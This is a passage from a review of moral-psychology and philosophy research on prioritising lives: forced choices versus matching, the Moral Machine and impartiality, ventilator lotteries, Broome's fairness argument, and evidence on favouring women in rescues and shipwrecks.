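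A better test would be to randomly assign people to answer anonymously or under their own names, or to measure how much each person cares about approval. Erlandsson and colleagues did neither, but they suggest measuring political orientation and concern for political correctness. They argue that people on the left should find it easier to justify choosing women, as compensation for social inequality, and that people on the right should find it easier to justify choosing compatriots, because they would not want to seem disloyal.

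The reversal at four women against six men does not rule out concealment. When the choice is between six women and six men, a person can choose the women and say they had to pick somebody. That excuse is not available for choosing four women over six men, so someone who privately values women more might show it only when the numbers are equal.

### The prominence effect

The idea that people look for a reason began with choices that nobody would be ashamed of. In an experiment published in 1975, the psychologist Paul Slovic asked people to compare baseball players on home runs and batting average, the share of a player's official turns at bat that end in a hit. In one pair, described by Erlandsson and colleagues, one player had a batting average of .273 and 26 home runs, and the other had an average of .287 and a blank for home runs. Participants filled in the number that would make the two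 players equally valuable to their team. In a later session they chose between the players they had equated, and they systematically favoured the one with the higher batting average. Hardly anyone would feel a need to hide how much they value batting average, so matching and choosing can differ even when people have nothing to hide.

Slovic, Amos Tversky and Shmuel Sattath developed this finding in 1988 into the theory of the prominence effect. A person has to weigh one attribute against the other to produce a matching number, but can choose by picking the option that is better on the most important attribute, which gives them a reason they can defend. Suppose someone counts a child as 1.3 adults when matching, and so equates 100 children with 130 adults. If having to choose raises that weight to 1.6, the 100 children count for as much as 160 adults, and the person picks the children's project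 over the adults' project. The person hid nothing when matching, because the weight itself depends on the task.

Persson, Erlandsson and colleagues (2022), in *The prominence effect in health-care priority setting*, found a similar gap when people weighed health against money. They surveyed 1,217 Swedish adults about a cancer treatment that costs a million kronor per patient and kills 1 per cent of patients. Participants filled in the cost at which an otherwise identical treatment that kills nobody would be equally attractive. They later chose between the two treatments at the prices they had set, and 90 per cent chose the safer one. In another scenario, about a spinal disc treatment that paralysed 2 per cent of patients, 94 per cent chose the safer one. Members of an international society for priority setting in health care, most of whom had professional experience of the subject, chose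 the safer treatments 81 and 86 per cent of the time.

These percentages exclude everyone who set the cost of the safer treatment at or below that of the riskier one, which was nearly half of the Swedish public in the cancer scenario. Persson and colleagues think most of those answers were protests against putting a price on safety. They acknowledge that the design shows how common the effect is but not how large, since even a slight preference for safety would decide a choice between two treatments that a person finds equally good. They suggest asking how much more the safer treatment would have to cost before people stopped choosing it.

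When Erlandsson compared ratings with choices, having to choose moved people towards the favoured group, even when this meant helping fewer patients. Among people who rated a project for four children and one for six adults side by side, 38 per cent preferred the children's project (counting half of those who rated the two equally), compared with 60 per cent of people who had to choose. The figures were 39 and 59 per cent for patients with healthy habits, and 38 and 70 per cent for one relative against three strangers. Dividing a budget gave results in between. As Erlandsson points out, a forced choice differs from a rating both in ruling out ties and in asking for a different kind of answer. Researchers could separate these effects by forbidding equal ratings or by letting people decline to choose.

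The prominence effect, which is the tendency to give extra weight to the more important attribute, explains the preference for women less well, because most people who saw four women and six men chose the six men. In 2020, Erlandsson and colleagues listed being female among the attributes more prominent than the number of lives saved. Erlandsson's 2021 list includes children, innocent patients, patients who need help now and the ingroup, but not women.

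Equal numbers give no reason to choose either project, so people may rely on whatever else distinguishes the two. Erlandsson suggests that people find treating the sexes equally easiest to defend, and that when a forced choice makes this impossible, they choose the next easiest option to defend, helping women. Tossing a coin would also treat the sexes equally, but a 2010 article by Keren and Teigen, which Erlandsson and colleagues cite, reports that people see a coin toss as fair but inappropriate for life-and-death decisions. Erlandsson and colleagues also cite a 2018 experiment by Capraro and Rand, in which people's decisions changed dramatically depending on which option the researchers presented as the moral one. They conclude that most people have no specific and stable preference in these dilemmas and mainly want to express the attitude they think others accept. On that view, the equal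 number and the choice of women both come from a wish for approval, and neither conceals the person's real valuation.

### Attributes that are easy to evaluate and attributes that are easy to justify

Whether people act on a difference between patients also depends on whether they can tell what the difference means. Li and Hsee (2019), whose theory Erlandsson applies to helping, call an attribute easy to evaluate if people can judge it without a comparison, and easy to justify if people think it should affect the decision. In an experiment Hsee published in 1996, people who saw only one dictionary would pay more for a pristine one with 10,000 entries than for one with 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw both would pay more for the one with 20,000 entries. Almost anyone would agree that the number of entries should count, but few people know whether 10,000 is a lot without another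 dictionary to compare.

The number of patients works the same way. Rated alone, a project that treated all four patients in need scored 73 out of 100, and one that treated six of 100 patients scored 44. Four out of four is clearly the highest possible proportion, but six is hard to judge without another number to compare it with. When other people had to choose between the two projects, only 46 per cent chose the one that treated four.

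According to this theory, each choice between four and six patients sets an attribute against the number of people helped, which nearly everyone accepts as a good reason. The fewest participants chose the four patients when the groups differed in sex. Somewhat more did when the groups differed in nationality, and more still when they differed in age or innocence. The share was highest for time, with 80 per cent choosing to treat four patients now instead of six in a year.

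Erlandsson risks circular reasoning by inferring how justifiable an attribute is from how often people act on it, then using justifiability to explain why they act on it. If researchers first asked a separate group which attributes ought to count, they could use the answers to predict people's choices and test the theory.

### Reasons people give after choosing

Researchers can also ask people why they chose as they did. In *Choice-justifications after allocating resources in helping dilemmas*, Erlandsson, Björklund and Bäckström (2017) had Swedish students divide five kronor between two charity projects, one for underprivileged children and one for lonely old people. One project was in Sweden and the other in Canada, and the students could not split the money evenly. Of 180 students, 117 gave more to the Swedish project. The students then ranked eight possible reasons for their choice. Of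 those who favoured the Swedish project, 40 per cent ranked a greater responsibility or obligation to help first, compared with 14 per cent of those who favoured the Canadian one. Only 12 students gave first place to either having divided the money at random or finding one project more interesting, so very few saw their decision as random.

The contrast was sharper in another study, in which different participants chose between helping 30 animals in Sweden and 30 in Poland. About 48 per cent of those who chose the Swedish animals named responsibility as their most important reason, compared with 3 per cent of those who chose the Polish ones. People who favour their own country can evidently give a reason for it, but they may have found that reason after they chose. Erlandsson and colleagues warn that such justifications may not be people's real reasons and that people may give them to make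 a good impression.

A third set of answers shows why the warning matters. Participants chose between a project that would save all 30 animals at risk and one that would save 4 per cent of 800, which is 32. Of 147 people, 89 chose the first project. Among those 89, three quarters of the people who then named a most important reason picked one about effectiveness, such as doing more good or making a greater difference, although their project would save two fewer animals. They had either misjudged what the two projects would achieve or found a reason that sounded good. None of these dilemmas asked people to choose between women and men, so the answers cannot show what people would say about that choice.

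### Saving fewer but poorer people

Researchers can get better evidence about what drives a choice by changing the reasons people have in mind before they choose. Paolacci and Yalcin (2020), in *Fewer but poorer*, tested a preference for helping the poor this way. In one study, 200 people read about a virus in two imaginary countries, Naruba and Sangala. A $10 donation would buy antidotes for four to six people in Naruba, or for two to four in Sangala, where shipping cost more. Nobody in either country could get the antidote any other way, however rich they were. When the text described both countries only as very underdeveloped, 16 per cent chose Sangala. When it gave figures showing that Sangala was poorer, 42 per cent did, and people found the decision harder.

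Another study, with 303 people, gave similar results. When the text left out economic conditions, 21 per cent chose Sangala, and when it described Sangala as worse off, 41 per cent did. Participants' belief that donating to Sangala would make the world fairer and more equal accounted for part of the effect, although the money paid only for antidotes. In a supplementary study, fewer people gave up lives for the poorer country if its inhabitants had caused their own poverty by overharvesting their crops.

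Few people would be ashamed of wanting to help the poor, so concealment is an unlikely explanation here. About four in ten people chose to save fewer lives when they had a respectable reason to do so. Without one, 16 and 21 per cent still did. This suggests that a good part of the 31 per cent who chose four women over six men may also have had no particular wish to favour women.

Paolacci and Yalcin also found the preference with real money, when they promised $100 to whichever of two charities more participants chose. One needed $1,100 to prevent a young child's death and the other $2,500. The share who chose the more expensive charity rose from 25 to 43 per cent when participants read that it worked in the poorer country. Those participants may have assumed that people there had less access to other treatment, which would have been a reason to expect a donation to do more good. The antidote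 story rules out that assumption.

In the last study, 300 people read about the antidotes and the poorer Sangala. Before choosing, half of them ranked five considerations by importance: lives saved per donation, and the country's population, unemployment, literacy and average income. Of those who did the ranking, 92 per cent put lives saved first and 23 per cent chose Sangala, compared with 46 per cent of those who did no ranking.

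If people had a firm valuation of poorer lives, a preliminary ranking question should not halve the number who act on it. Many seem to settle on a reason while they are choosing, and on a different one if they have thought about it in advance. A simpler explanation may also apply, which is that people who have just ranked lives first may feel obliged to be consistent. The list may have skewed the answers too, since it split poverty into income, literacy and unemployment and had no entry for helping the worst off. Even so, only 8 per cent had put anything other than lives first, so at least 15 per cent of the group ranked lives highest and then chose to save fewer of them.

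## Policies, single cases and the option to treat patients equally

In the forced choices described so far, participants could toss a coin but still had to report one of the two projects as their choice. An equal-treatment option lets people refuse to favour either patient, for example by drawing lots. With this option available, nearly everyone uses it for some differences between patients, but far fewer people use it for others. Answers also depend on whether people are judging a single case or a rule that covers many cases.

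### Forced choices in the Moral Machine

The largest survey of forced choices between lives is the Moral Machine, a website where visitors decide what a self-driving car should do when its brakes fail and it cannot avoid killing someone. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reported 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Each session presented 13 accidents, each with two possible outcomes. In one, the car can stay on course and kill two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal, or swerve and kill its three passengers (a man, a woman and a boy). The accidents varied in nine respects, including the number of people at risk and their sex, age and social status.

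Because several attributes varied at once, the researchers used conjoint analysis, which estimates the effect of each attribute on people's choices by averaging over the others. The probability of being spared was 0.49 higher for young characters than for older ones, so when people had to choose between the two, they saved the young about three times in four. The preference for women was much weaker, but both male and female visitors showed it.

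These results conflict with a 2017 proposal by a German government commission to prohibit self-driving cars from distinguishing between people by personal features such as age. Awad and colleagues warned that governments that give children no special status should expect a backlash when a self-driving car sacrifices children, but they did not argue that governments must follow public opinion.

A visitor who agreed with the German commission could not say so, because every answer saved one side and killed the other. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, suspected that this forced choice had produced much of the apparent favouritism. They asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain how self-driving cars should be programmed, taking one attribute at a time. About half, picked at random, had only two possible answers, such as killing men to save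 women or the reverse. The rest could also choose to treat the lives of both groups equally. When there were only two answers, 87.7 per cent chose to save women, but when equal treatment was an option, 97.9 per cent chose it.

Different people gave these answers, but random assignment makes the two groups comparable. At most 2.1 per cent of the people offered three answers wanted to favour women, so it seems that about 86 in every 100 people would save the women only if they had to favour somebody. This fits a tie-break preference, but the question did not mention numbers, so it could not test whether people would save fewer women instead of more men.

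The wording favoured the equal-treatment answer, because the other two answers mentioned killing. In a second study, with 843 Americans, Bigman and Gray reworded that answer to say that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Equal treatment was still chosen by 92.6 per cent for sex and 84.7 per cent for social status, but for lawfulness 53.1 per cent preferred to spare people who obey the law.

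In a third study, 89.9 per cent of 993 Americans preferred a car that considers only the situation, such as how many people it can save, to one that also considers personal features such as age, sex and status. Participants had to accept all of these personal features or none, even if they wanted age to count but not sex or status.

### The reply from the Moral Machine's designers

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, who designed the Moral Machine, argued in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* that the new method had biases of its own. The equal-treatment answer, they wrote, could just as accurately have said that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". They noted that on half of the questions, support for equal treatment was 16 to 27 percentage points lower with the less flattering wording of the second study. For sex, though, it was only about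 5 points lower.

Awad and colleagues also argued that visitors to the Moral Machine could have ignored age. The two outcomes of every accident differed in at least two respects, so visitors could have chosen by another one, such as whether the car had to swerve. If millions of people had done this, the analysis would have shown no preference for the young. This is true, but visitors would have had to work out the strategy and stick to it.

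Their best evidence comes from a part of the website they had not previously published. After their 13 decisions, visitors could set a slider for each attribute, where the midpoint meant that the attribute should not count. Among the 585,531 people who moved at least one slider, the most common setting for sex was the midpoint. For age, most settings clearly favoured saving the young. Social status was the only attribute for which the slider settings contradicted the choices. Visitors had favoured people of high status in the accidents but most often set the slider to the midpoint.

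Each slider started at an estimate based on the visitor's own decisions, which may have kept people's answers close to their earlier choices. But the pattern was the same when the researchers counted only people who had moved the relevant slider. Both sides' data therefore show that people usually say sex should not count when they have that option. The results differ on age, where about 80 per cent of Bigman and Gray's first sample chose equal treatment.

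### What equal treatment would require

A programmer could not turn "treat both groups equally" into an instruction for a car that is about to hit one of two people. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) argue in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles* that "equally" is ambiguous and that impartiality describes people's preference better. They use Gert's purely formal notion of impartiality, which rules out deciding by features such as sex and age. This notion does not settle who dies, so it has to be combined with a decision rule.

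The car could be impartial between the two kinds of victim by choosing at random, alternating between them from one accident to the next, or always staying on course. Suppose a woman is in the car's path and it can avoid her only by hitting a man. A car that always stays on course will kill the woman. It would have killed the man if their positions had been reversed, so the decision is impartial, but the two people have neither the same outcome nor the same chance of survival. Someone who understands equal treatment as equal chances would therefore reject the rule of always staying on course.

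Staying on course can also kill more people than necessary. If a mother and her child are both in the car's path, and it can swerve to spare only one of them, staying on course kills both. Paulo and colleagues suggest combining rules in such cases, for instance by choosing at random among the options that save the most lives.

The 102 participants each answered nine questions, and each question offered two ways of favouring somebody and one of three impartial rules. Participants chose the rule 76.1 per cent of the time when it was staying on course, 67.0 per cent when it was choosing at random and 61.1 per cent when it was alternating. Their choices depended more on who the potential victims were than on which rule was offered. They chose an impartial rule 89.5 per cent of the time for a man and a woman, 73.5 per cent for a doctor and a homeless person, and 41.2 per cent for a child and an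 elderly person.

The result for age is far below the 77.3 and 61.1 per cent that Bigman and Gray found in their first two studies. Paulo and colleagues think the framing may explain the difference, since their participants saw what an impartial car would do. If they are right, some of the support for treating young and old equally would disappear if people were told what equal treatment involves. However, the sample was small, and participants may have favoured staying on course for reasons that have little to do with impartiality, because many people think it is worse to kill by acting than by doing nothing.

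### Ventilators and the option to draw lots

When two patients arrive at a hospital together, there is no default option like staying on course, and the obvious impartial rule is to draw lots. Gradwohl, Neth and colleagues (2024), in *Explicit discrimination and ingroup favoritism, but no implicit biases*, offered that option to 2,296 people recruited online between March and September 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Participants decided who should get the last ventilator in 19 pairs of patients. They read that the patient who got it would live and the other would die, and that the two differed in only one respect, which did not affect their chances of survival. They could pick either patient or have the doctor decide at random, for example by lottery or coin toss.

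On average, people picked a patient 49.5 per cent of the time and otherwise chose to draw lots. When they picked a patient, 74 per cent of their choices went to the one the researchers had expected them to favour. Of the participants, 4.2 per cent drew lots for every pair and 7.2 per cent never did. The rest, almost nine in ten, drew lots for some pairs but not others, so they treated only some differences between patients as a reason to save one over the other.

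The pairs differed in how often people drew lots and in how far those who picked a patient agreed. For sex, ethnicity and religiosity, people often drew lots, and the rest only weakly favoured one group. When one patient gave to charity, 61.7 per cent drew lots, compared with 56.2 per cent when one had a flu vaccination, 50.4 per cent when one was an organ donor and 42.0 per cent when one evaded taxes. People were much less willing to draw lots when one patient had young children than when one had adult children. They strongly favoured health professionals, perhaps because hospitals needed them in the pandemic.

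Age and heavy drinking show why both measures matter. Fewer people drew lots between an old and a young patient than between a heavy drinker and someone who drank less, but those who picked a patient agreed less about age than about drinking. Gradwohl and colleagues suggest that most people who chose by age favoured the young, while some favoured the old because they thought them needier or more deserving.

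Gradwohl and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may dislike drawing lots, which would make favouritism appear stronger than it is, and that others may have chosen to do so when patients differed in sex or ethnicity because it looked better.

### A test for disguised favouritism

People can also use a lottery to favour someone while appearing fair. To test whether they do, Gradwohl and colleagues changed the situation for some participants in two of the survey's six rounds, so that one patient had arrived earlier and was already on the ventilator. Participants could leave the ventilator with that patient, move it to the other patient or draw lots for it.

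If the heavy drinker has the ventilator, drawing lots instead of leaving it there raises the lighter drinker's chance of survival from zero to 50 per cent. If the lighter drinker has it, drawing lots lowers their chance from 100 to 50 per cent. Someone who wanted to save the lighter drinker without openly taking the ventilator from the heavy drinker would therefore call for a lottery more often when the heavy drinker had it.

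Participants did not do this. They drew lots slightly more often when the favoured patient had the ventilator, but the difference could easily be due to chance (odds ratio 1.17, p = 0.56). Instead, they showed their favouritism openly. They usually left the ventilator where it was, but the odds that a patient would keep it were almost three times as high for favoured patients as for the others.

This is evidence against the idea that people use a fair procedure to hide that they value patients unequally, but the test could have missed some concealment. Once a patient was on the ventilator, the odds of drawing lots fell to about a seventh, so there were few lotteries in which a bias could show. People who are willing to move a ventilator openly also have little need to hide their preference.

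### Supporting a decision but not the rule

The participants who favoured health professionals were judging single cases, whereas Buckwalter and Peterson (2020), in *Public attitudes toward allocating scarce resources in the COVID-19 pandemic*, asked Americans about hospital policies. Participants rated from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral, whether a policy was good and whether they would choose that hospital for themselves or someone they loved. When there was not enough treatment for everyone, putting those who would contribute most to society first scored 2.23, treating the sickest first scored 5.10, and treating those with the best chance of recovery first scored 4.59. Participants also disliked treating people in order of arrival (3.50), the only egalitarian policy in the study, which did not include a lottery.

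A policy about contributions to society is broader than a choice between a nurse and a business executive, so people could consistently reject the policy and favour the nurse. Caviola, Schubert and Mogensen (2021) made a closer comparison in *Should you save the more useful?*, using eight experiments with 2,310 people. In one scenario, a hospital board has a single kidney and two patients who need it. One is a doctor who performs life-saving heart surgery that very few people can do. The other is similar in age, health and family but has been unemployed for a long time. Some participants judged a proposal to prioritise the doctor in this emergency, and others judged a proposal to make this a general rule.

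The table shows average support on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). In the first five rows, some people judged the decision and others judged the rule.

| Scenario and type of rule | Single decision | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney, rule for future emergencies | 5.18 | 3.28 |
| Kidney, rule prompted by the present emergency | 5.18 | 4.41 |
| Kidney, the same, but the rule will lapse after a day | 4.97 | 4.09 |
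| Kidney, rule only for a doctor and an unemployed person who are otherwise alike | 5.10 | 3.91 |
| Burning building, judged separately | 5.15 | 4.06 |
| Burning building, judged side by side | 4.57 | 4.33 |

In an earlier experiment about rescuing people from a volcanic island, Caviola and colleagues found no reliable difference between having a government decide and having a group of friends with a boat decide. The gap also appeared when the choice was between a firefighter and a telemarketer, and in a dilemma about throwing one passenger out of a sinking lifeboat to save the rest.

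People may oppose the rule because they fear that officials might misuse it by declaring their friends useful. Participants did expect worse long-term consequences from the rule. But support was still lower than for the single decision when the rule would lapse after a day, and when it covered only cases just like that decision. Caviola and colleagues concede that people might still have worried about the signal such a rule would send. They also suggest that people dislike weighing one life against another unless they have to, as in an emergency. A rule made in advance can seem like an unnecessary decision about whose life matters more.

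When the same people judged the decision and the rule side by side, 75 per cent supported both equally, 17 per cent supported the single decision more and 8 per cent supported the rule more. If most people had a good reason to judge the two differently, they should still have done so when they saw both. The answers converged mainly through a fall in support for the single decision, which people apparently came to doubt when they saw the rule. Seeing the decision did not make them more willing to accept the rule.

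Another result complicates the idea that people reject such choices because they believe in equal moral worth. Caviola and colleagues asked participants whether each proposal suggested that some people have higher moral worth than others. Most thought so, with average agreement of 5.87 for the single decision and 6.06 for the rule, a difference that could be due to chance. Yet participants on average leaned towards supporting the single decision.

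None of these experiments compared women with men, and the preference for women does not seem to depend on asking about a single case. Bigman and Gray asked about a general rule for programming cars, and 87.7 per cent still chose to save women when they had to favour one sex. The preference almost disappeared when people could choose equal treatment.

### The argument that equal claims require a lottery

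If a hospital treats women and men equally and has one treatment for two patients, it still has to decide who gets it. The philosopher John Broome argues that it should draw lots. In *Selecting people randomly* (1984), he asked when fairness requires a random choice, and he later developed an answer that Christian Piller reconstructs in *Treating Broome Fairly*. The argument below applies that answer to two patients with the same need and the same prospects.

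1. Each patient has a claim to the treatment, which means that the doctor has a duty to that patient to provide it. The two claims are equally strong.
2. Fairness requires the doctor to treat equal claims equally. This concerns only how the patients fare relative to each other, so a doctor who gives neither of them anything has treated them fairly.
3. The doctor cannot divide the treatment, so the only perfectly fair option is to withhold it from both.
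4. Wasting the treatment would be worse than treating one patient unfairly, so someone should get it.
5. A lottery gives both patients the same chance. This goes part of the way towards treating their claims equally, and simply handing the treatment to one of them does not.
6. The doctor should therefore hold a lottery, unless some other consideration outweighs the gain in fairness.

The condition in the last step matters when the numbers are unequal. In *Kamm on fairness*, Broome (1998) holds that tossing a coin is the only fair way to choose between saving five people and saving one, but that a rescuer should save the five directly because the greater good outweighs fairness. Broome thus agrees with Taurek about what is fair but not about what the rescuer should do. This reasoning favours saving six men over four women without a lottery, but tossing a coin when the choice is between six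 women and six men.

People who would favour one kind of patient can challenge the first premise by arguing that patients' claims are unequal. Piller points out that Broome's theory does not settle whether age makes them unequal. A young patient's claim is stronger if people have a claim to a reasonably long life, but age makes no difference if they have a claim only to medical attention.

In *From Choice to Chance?*, the philosopher Tim Henning accepts that two claims can be equally strong but challenges the fifth premise, doubting that this creates a duty to hold a lottery. Broome describes an equal chance as a "surrogate satisfaction" of a claim, and Henning asks how a chance of a kidney could partly satisfy a claim to a kidney. In one of Henning's examples, several hungry people need the only can of food. Giving everyone a can opener first would not give the losers a substitute for the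 food, although everyone would want an opener if the food were handed out separately. A chance of getting something may likewise be worth having only as a means to getting it.

Another example compares two ways of choosing whether to save you or someone else. In one, the rescuers hold a fair lottery. In the other, they save the person whose name somebody wrote on a piece of paper earlier, and you think either name is equally likely. Your prospects look the same in both cases, so it seems you have no self-interested reason to pay for the lottery. If the chance were a benefit in itself, the lottery would give you that benefit in addition to a 50 per cent prospect of survival, which Henning regards as counting the same thing twice.

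Defenders of the lottery can reply that fairness, as Piller describes it, concerns how people fare relative to each other and does not require that anyone benefit. Whoever wrote the name may have picked a woman because she was a woman, in which case the man never had the same chance, even if he did not know it. The two sides disagree about whether equal odds can make treatment fairer if the odds are worth nothing in themselves.

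Henning does not claim to have proved that no duty exists, and thinks lotteries can be useful for other reasons, such as sparing people a hard decision. But if there is no duty, a rescuer may pick someone on subjective grounds or on a whim. A person who breaks a tie in favour of a woman for a harmless reason would then not wrong the man.

This conclusion is easier to accept for one rescuer than for a health service. If doctors break ties on unrelated whims, women and men will each get the treatment about half the time. If they choose as the American participants did after equating women and men, women will get it in about 82 of every 100 ties. Each doctor might have a harmless reason, but men as a group would face much worse odds. A lottery would prevent this, even if no single patient has a right to one.

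### Why people reject the coin

People often agree that the reasons on both sides are equally strong and still refuse to toss a coin. In *Decisions by coin toss*, Keren and Teigen (2010) gave students in the Netherlands a case with one place in intensive care and two victims of a car crash. One was a 69-year-old woman, and the other was a 32-year-old man who had caused the crash but had longer to live. Of the students asked to judge the arguments, 59 per cent said they were equally strong. Of a separate group asked to choose what to do, 17 per cent would toss a coin. In a case about two patients who needed the same kidney, the figures were 53 and 26 per cent.

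The reluctance to toss a coin was specific to serious decisions. When two friends could not agree on a play or a concert, 52 per cent of students would toss a coin, slightly more than the 42 per cent who thought the arguments were equal. The reluctance also did not depend on the two patients being very different. Students who read about two middle-aged women, with nothing to tell them apart, rated the acceptability of a coin toss at 3.0 out of 10, about the same as students who read about the old woman and the young man.

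The wording made a large difference in another experiment with the same crash victims. When the option was to toss a coin, 30 per cent chose it, compared with 67 per cent when it was to "use a random device" and 78 per cent when it was to give both victims an equal chance. A coin toss is a random device that gives both an equal chance, so most people seem to accept the principle of equal chances but dislike tossing a coin to apply it. This may be why so few people left the decision to chance in the forced choices between medical projects.

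Keren and Teigen conclude that people see the coin toss as fair, but their evidence is mixed. Students ranked it the fairest of four ways of leaving the decision to chance, ahead of drawing a name, picking a room number at random and asking a nurse. But when students could also choose to save one of the victims outright, only 36 per cent called it the fairest option. Others rated its fairness at about 3 out of 10.

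A coin toss became more acceptable when there was reason to distrust the person choosing. In one version of the kidney case, the doctor discovered that one patient was a distant relative. The average rating for tossing a coin rose from 3.7 to 5.5 out of 10, close to the ratings for giving the kidney to either patient.

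## Sex: favouring women over men

The gap between stated impartiality and revealed favouritism is clearest for sex. About nine in ten people treat women and men as equal in matching tasks, but more than four in five of them pick the women when they have to choose.

### Choices by women and by men

Erlandsson and colleagues also reported these results by the sex of the person choosing.

| Study | Chooser | Matched the sexes equally | Equal matchers who then chose the women |
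|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Sweden) | Women | 86.8% | 97.4% (74 of 76) |
| 1 (Sweden) | Men | 91.0% | 67.2% (39 of 58) |
| 2 (United States) | Women | 94.0% | 91.2% (186 of 204) |
| 2 (United States) | Men | 95.8% | 74.0% (151 of 204) |

Loyalty to one's own sex and a shared norm of protecting women together fit the figures better than either motive does alone. If loyalty were the only motive, men would have picked the men, but most did not. Women also picked the women more often than men did, which a norm followed equally by both sexes would not explain.

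The American study gives better evidence about men than the Swedish one because it varied the order of the projects. In the Swedish study the women's project always came first, which may have raised the men's figure of 67.2 per cent considerably.

The shared preference for women contributes more than loyalty to one's own sex under both of the assumptions considered here, but the size of each depends on how much loyalty men feel. If men feel it as strongly as women do, loyalty raises the American women's figure and lowers the men's by the same amount, so it cancels out in their average of 82.6 per cent. The shared preference would then be worth about 33 points above an even split, and loyalty about 9 points either way. But *Worth the Risk?* (Graso, Reynolds and Aquino, 2023) cites evidence that women favour their own sex more than men do. If men feel no such loyalty, the shared preference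 is worth 24 points and loyalty adds 17 among women.

Another explanation is that men help women to look generous or well-off. Erlandsson and colleagues cite a 1986 review in which women received more help than men, especially from men. *Facilitating Collective Psychosocial Resilience in the Public in Emergencies* reports that, in a crowd crush at a concert by The Who, men tried to help women more than women tried to help men. But people filling in a questionnaire have few others to impress, and female respondents favoured women more often than male respondents did, so showing off is unlikely to explain the survey choices.

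*Beneficiary effects in prosocial decision making* also mentions benevolent sexism, an attitude that seems kind to women but treats them as fragile, less competent and in need of protection. Women can hold this attitude too, so it would explain why both sexes tend to favour women, but Erlandsson and colleagues did not measure it.

### Sex against chances of survival

In May 2020, Georgia Michailidou asked 1,842 Americans to decide two cases about COVID-19 patients (*Biases in COVID-19 Medical Resource Dilemmas*, 2021). In one case, two patients needed the only ventilator and would die without it. With it, one had a 39 per cent chance of survival and the other 31 per cent, and either could expect to live another 36 years after recovering. In the other, two patients with mild symptoms needed the same hospital bed. Both would survive in hospital, but if sent home, one had a 67 per cent chance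 of survival and the other 74 per cent. Michailidou varied the patients' sex, race and income at random.

Participants were 31.8 percentage points more likely to choose the patient with more to gain than the one with less, and 10.4 points more likely to choose a woman than a man. A patient's sex therefore had about a third as much influence as a difference of seven or eight percentage points in the chance of survival.

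In 913 cases, one patient was a man and the other a woman. Participants passed over the patient with more to gain in 240 of these cases, and 65.5 per cent of the patients they passed over were men. If men had more to gain in about half of the 913 cases, as random assignment makes likely, the patient with more to gain received the treatment about 66 per cent of the time if he was a man and 82 per cent if she was a woman. On these figures, the article's abstract overstates the gap when it describes men as "almost half as likely" to receive the treatment.

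The 18 per cent indicates how often people ignored the medical difference for other reasons, such as income or carelessness. The remaining 16 points suggest that some people have a trade-off preference for women, not just a tie-breaking one. Someone who picks a woman with a 31 per cent chance over a man with a 39 per cent chance must count her at least 1.26 times as heavily as him. Most people refused to choose four women over six men, which would require a weight of at least 1.5. These results suggest that a minority would sacrifice a little medical benefit to help a woman, but few would sacrifice a lot.

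### Accepting harm to men and to women

Experiments on harming people show a similar preference, although its size depends on the question. In *Moral Chivalry*, FeldmanHall, Dalgleish and colleagues (2016) asked 50 Americans whether they would push a man or a woman off a footbridge if that were the only way to stop a runaway trolley. 88 per cent said they would push the man, and female and male participants did not differ reliably. One participant explained that "women are fragile and it would be morally wrong" to push one.

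Another 152 people each read about a single bystander and rated how willing they would be to push that person, on a 10-point scale. The average was 3.3 for a man, 3.0 for a woman and 4.3 when the bystander's sex was not stated, so mentioning either sex made more difference than which sex it was. As with medical projects, the preference for women is much stronger when people have to choose between the sexes.

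In a further experiment, FeldmanHall and colleagues gave 57 British participants £20 each and told them that whatever they kept might grow up to tenfold. In each of 20 rounds, a participant could spend up to £1 to weaken or prevent an electric shock to another person, whose reactions they watched on video. Participants who saw a woman kept £8.76 on average, compared with £12.54 for those who saw a man. The participant's own sex made no reliable difference.

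These participants gave up money to protect a woman without comparing her with a man, so the result is stronger evidence of a real preference than a forced choice would be. However, the experiment used only one man and one woman, so a difference between them other than sex may have affected the result. Attractiveness probably doesn't explain it, because independent raters found the man more attractive and approachable.

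In follow-up surveys, FeldmanHall and colleagues found that people thought society considered it less acceptable to harm a woman for money than to harm a man. Yet people reported equally strong aversion to the shocks whether they read about a man or a woman. This suggests that a social norm explains the favouritism better than a stronger emotional reaction does. Participants also believed that women tolerate less pain, so they could pay more to spare a woman and still give equal weight to equal suffering.

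Graso and colleagues studied milder harms. In their first experiment, 160 Americans judged a workplace programme that reduced harassment and other mistreatment but offended and distressed some employees. Women rated the programme 4.64 out of 7 when it upset men and 3.10 when it upset women. Men rated it 4.44 and 4.31, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only about 50 of the participants were women. In a second experiment, 233 people judged treatments and programmes that benefited one sex at the other's expense, and again only women clearly preferred the versions that benefited women.

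In the third experiment, 225 people judged measures that helped children, patients or the elderly but harmed their carers. Women and men alike were more willing to accept harm to male carers. Loyalty to one's own sex would explain the two earlier results, but not this one. Graso and colleagues had expected the preference to disappear in these traditionally female roles, but it did not.

### Shipwrecks and other disasters

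The best-known rule for favouring women is "women and children first". On the *Titanic*, 70 per cent of the women and children survived, compared with 20 per cent of the men. *Gender, social norms, and survival in maritime disasters* (Elinder and Erixson, 2012) examines whether this was typical, using records of 18 shipwrecks between 1852 and 2011, with more than 15,000 people on board.

The *Titanic* was not typical. Excluding the *Titanic* and the *Lusitania*, which other researchers had already studied, 17.9 per cent of women and 34.6 per cent of men survived. Women had a clear survival advantage on only two of the 18 ships, the *Titanic* and the *Birkenhead*, and a clear disadvantage on 11. Crew members were 18.7 percentage points more likely to survive than passengers, which also suggests that many people saved themselves first.

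The captain's orders may have mattered. Five captains ordered women and children first, including those of the *Titanic* and the *Birkenhead*, and officers on the *Titanic* reportedly shot at men who disobeyed. Among the 16 other ships, women's survival rate relative to men's was 9.6 percentage points higher when the captain gave this order, though only three of those captains did.

Survival rates do not show whom people wanted to save, because men's greater strength helps them move quickly through the crowded, tilting corridors of a sinking ship. The gap between the sexes narrowed after the First World War, as Elinder and Erixson had predicted, because more women could swim and their clothes were less restrictive. They acknowledge that women could have had a slightly lower survival rate than men even if men had shown some chivalry, but regard a gap this large as evidence that men rarely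 put women first.

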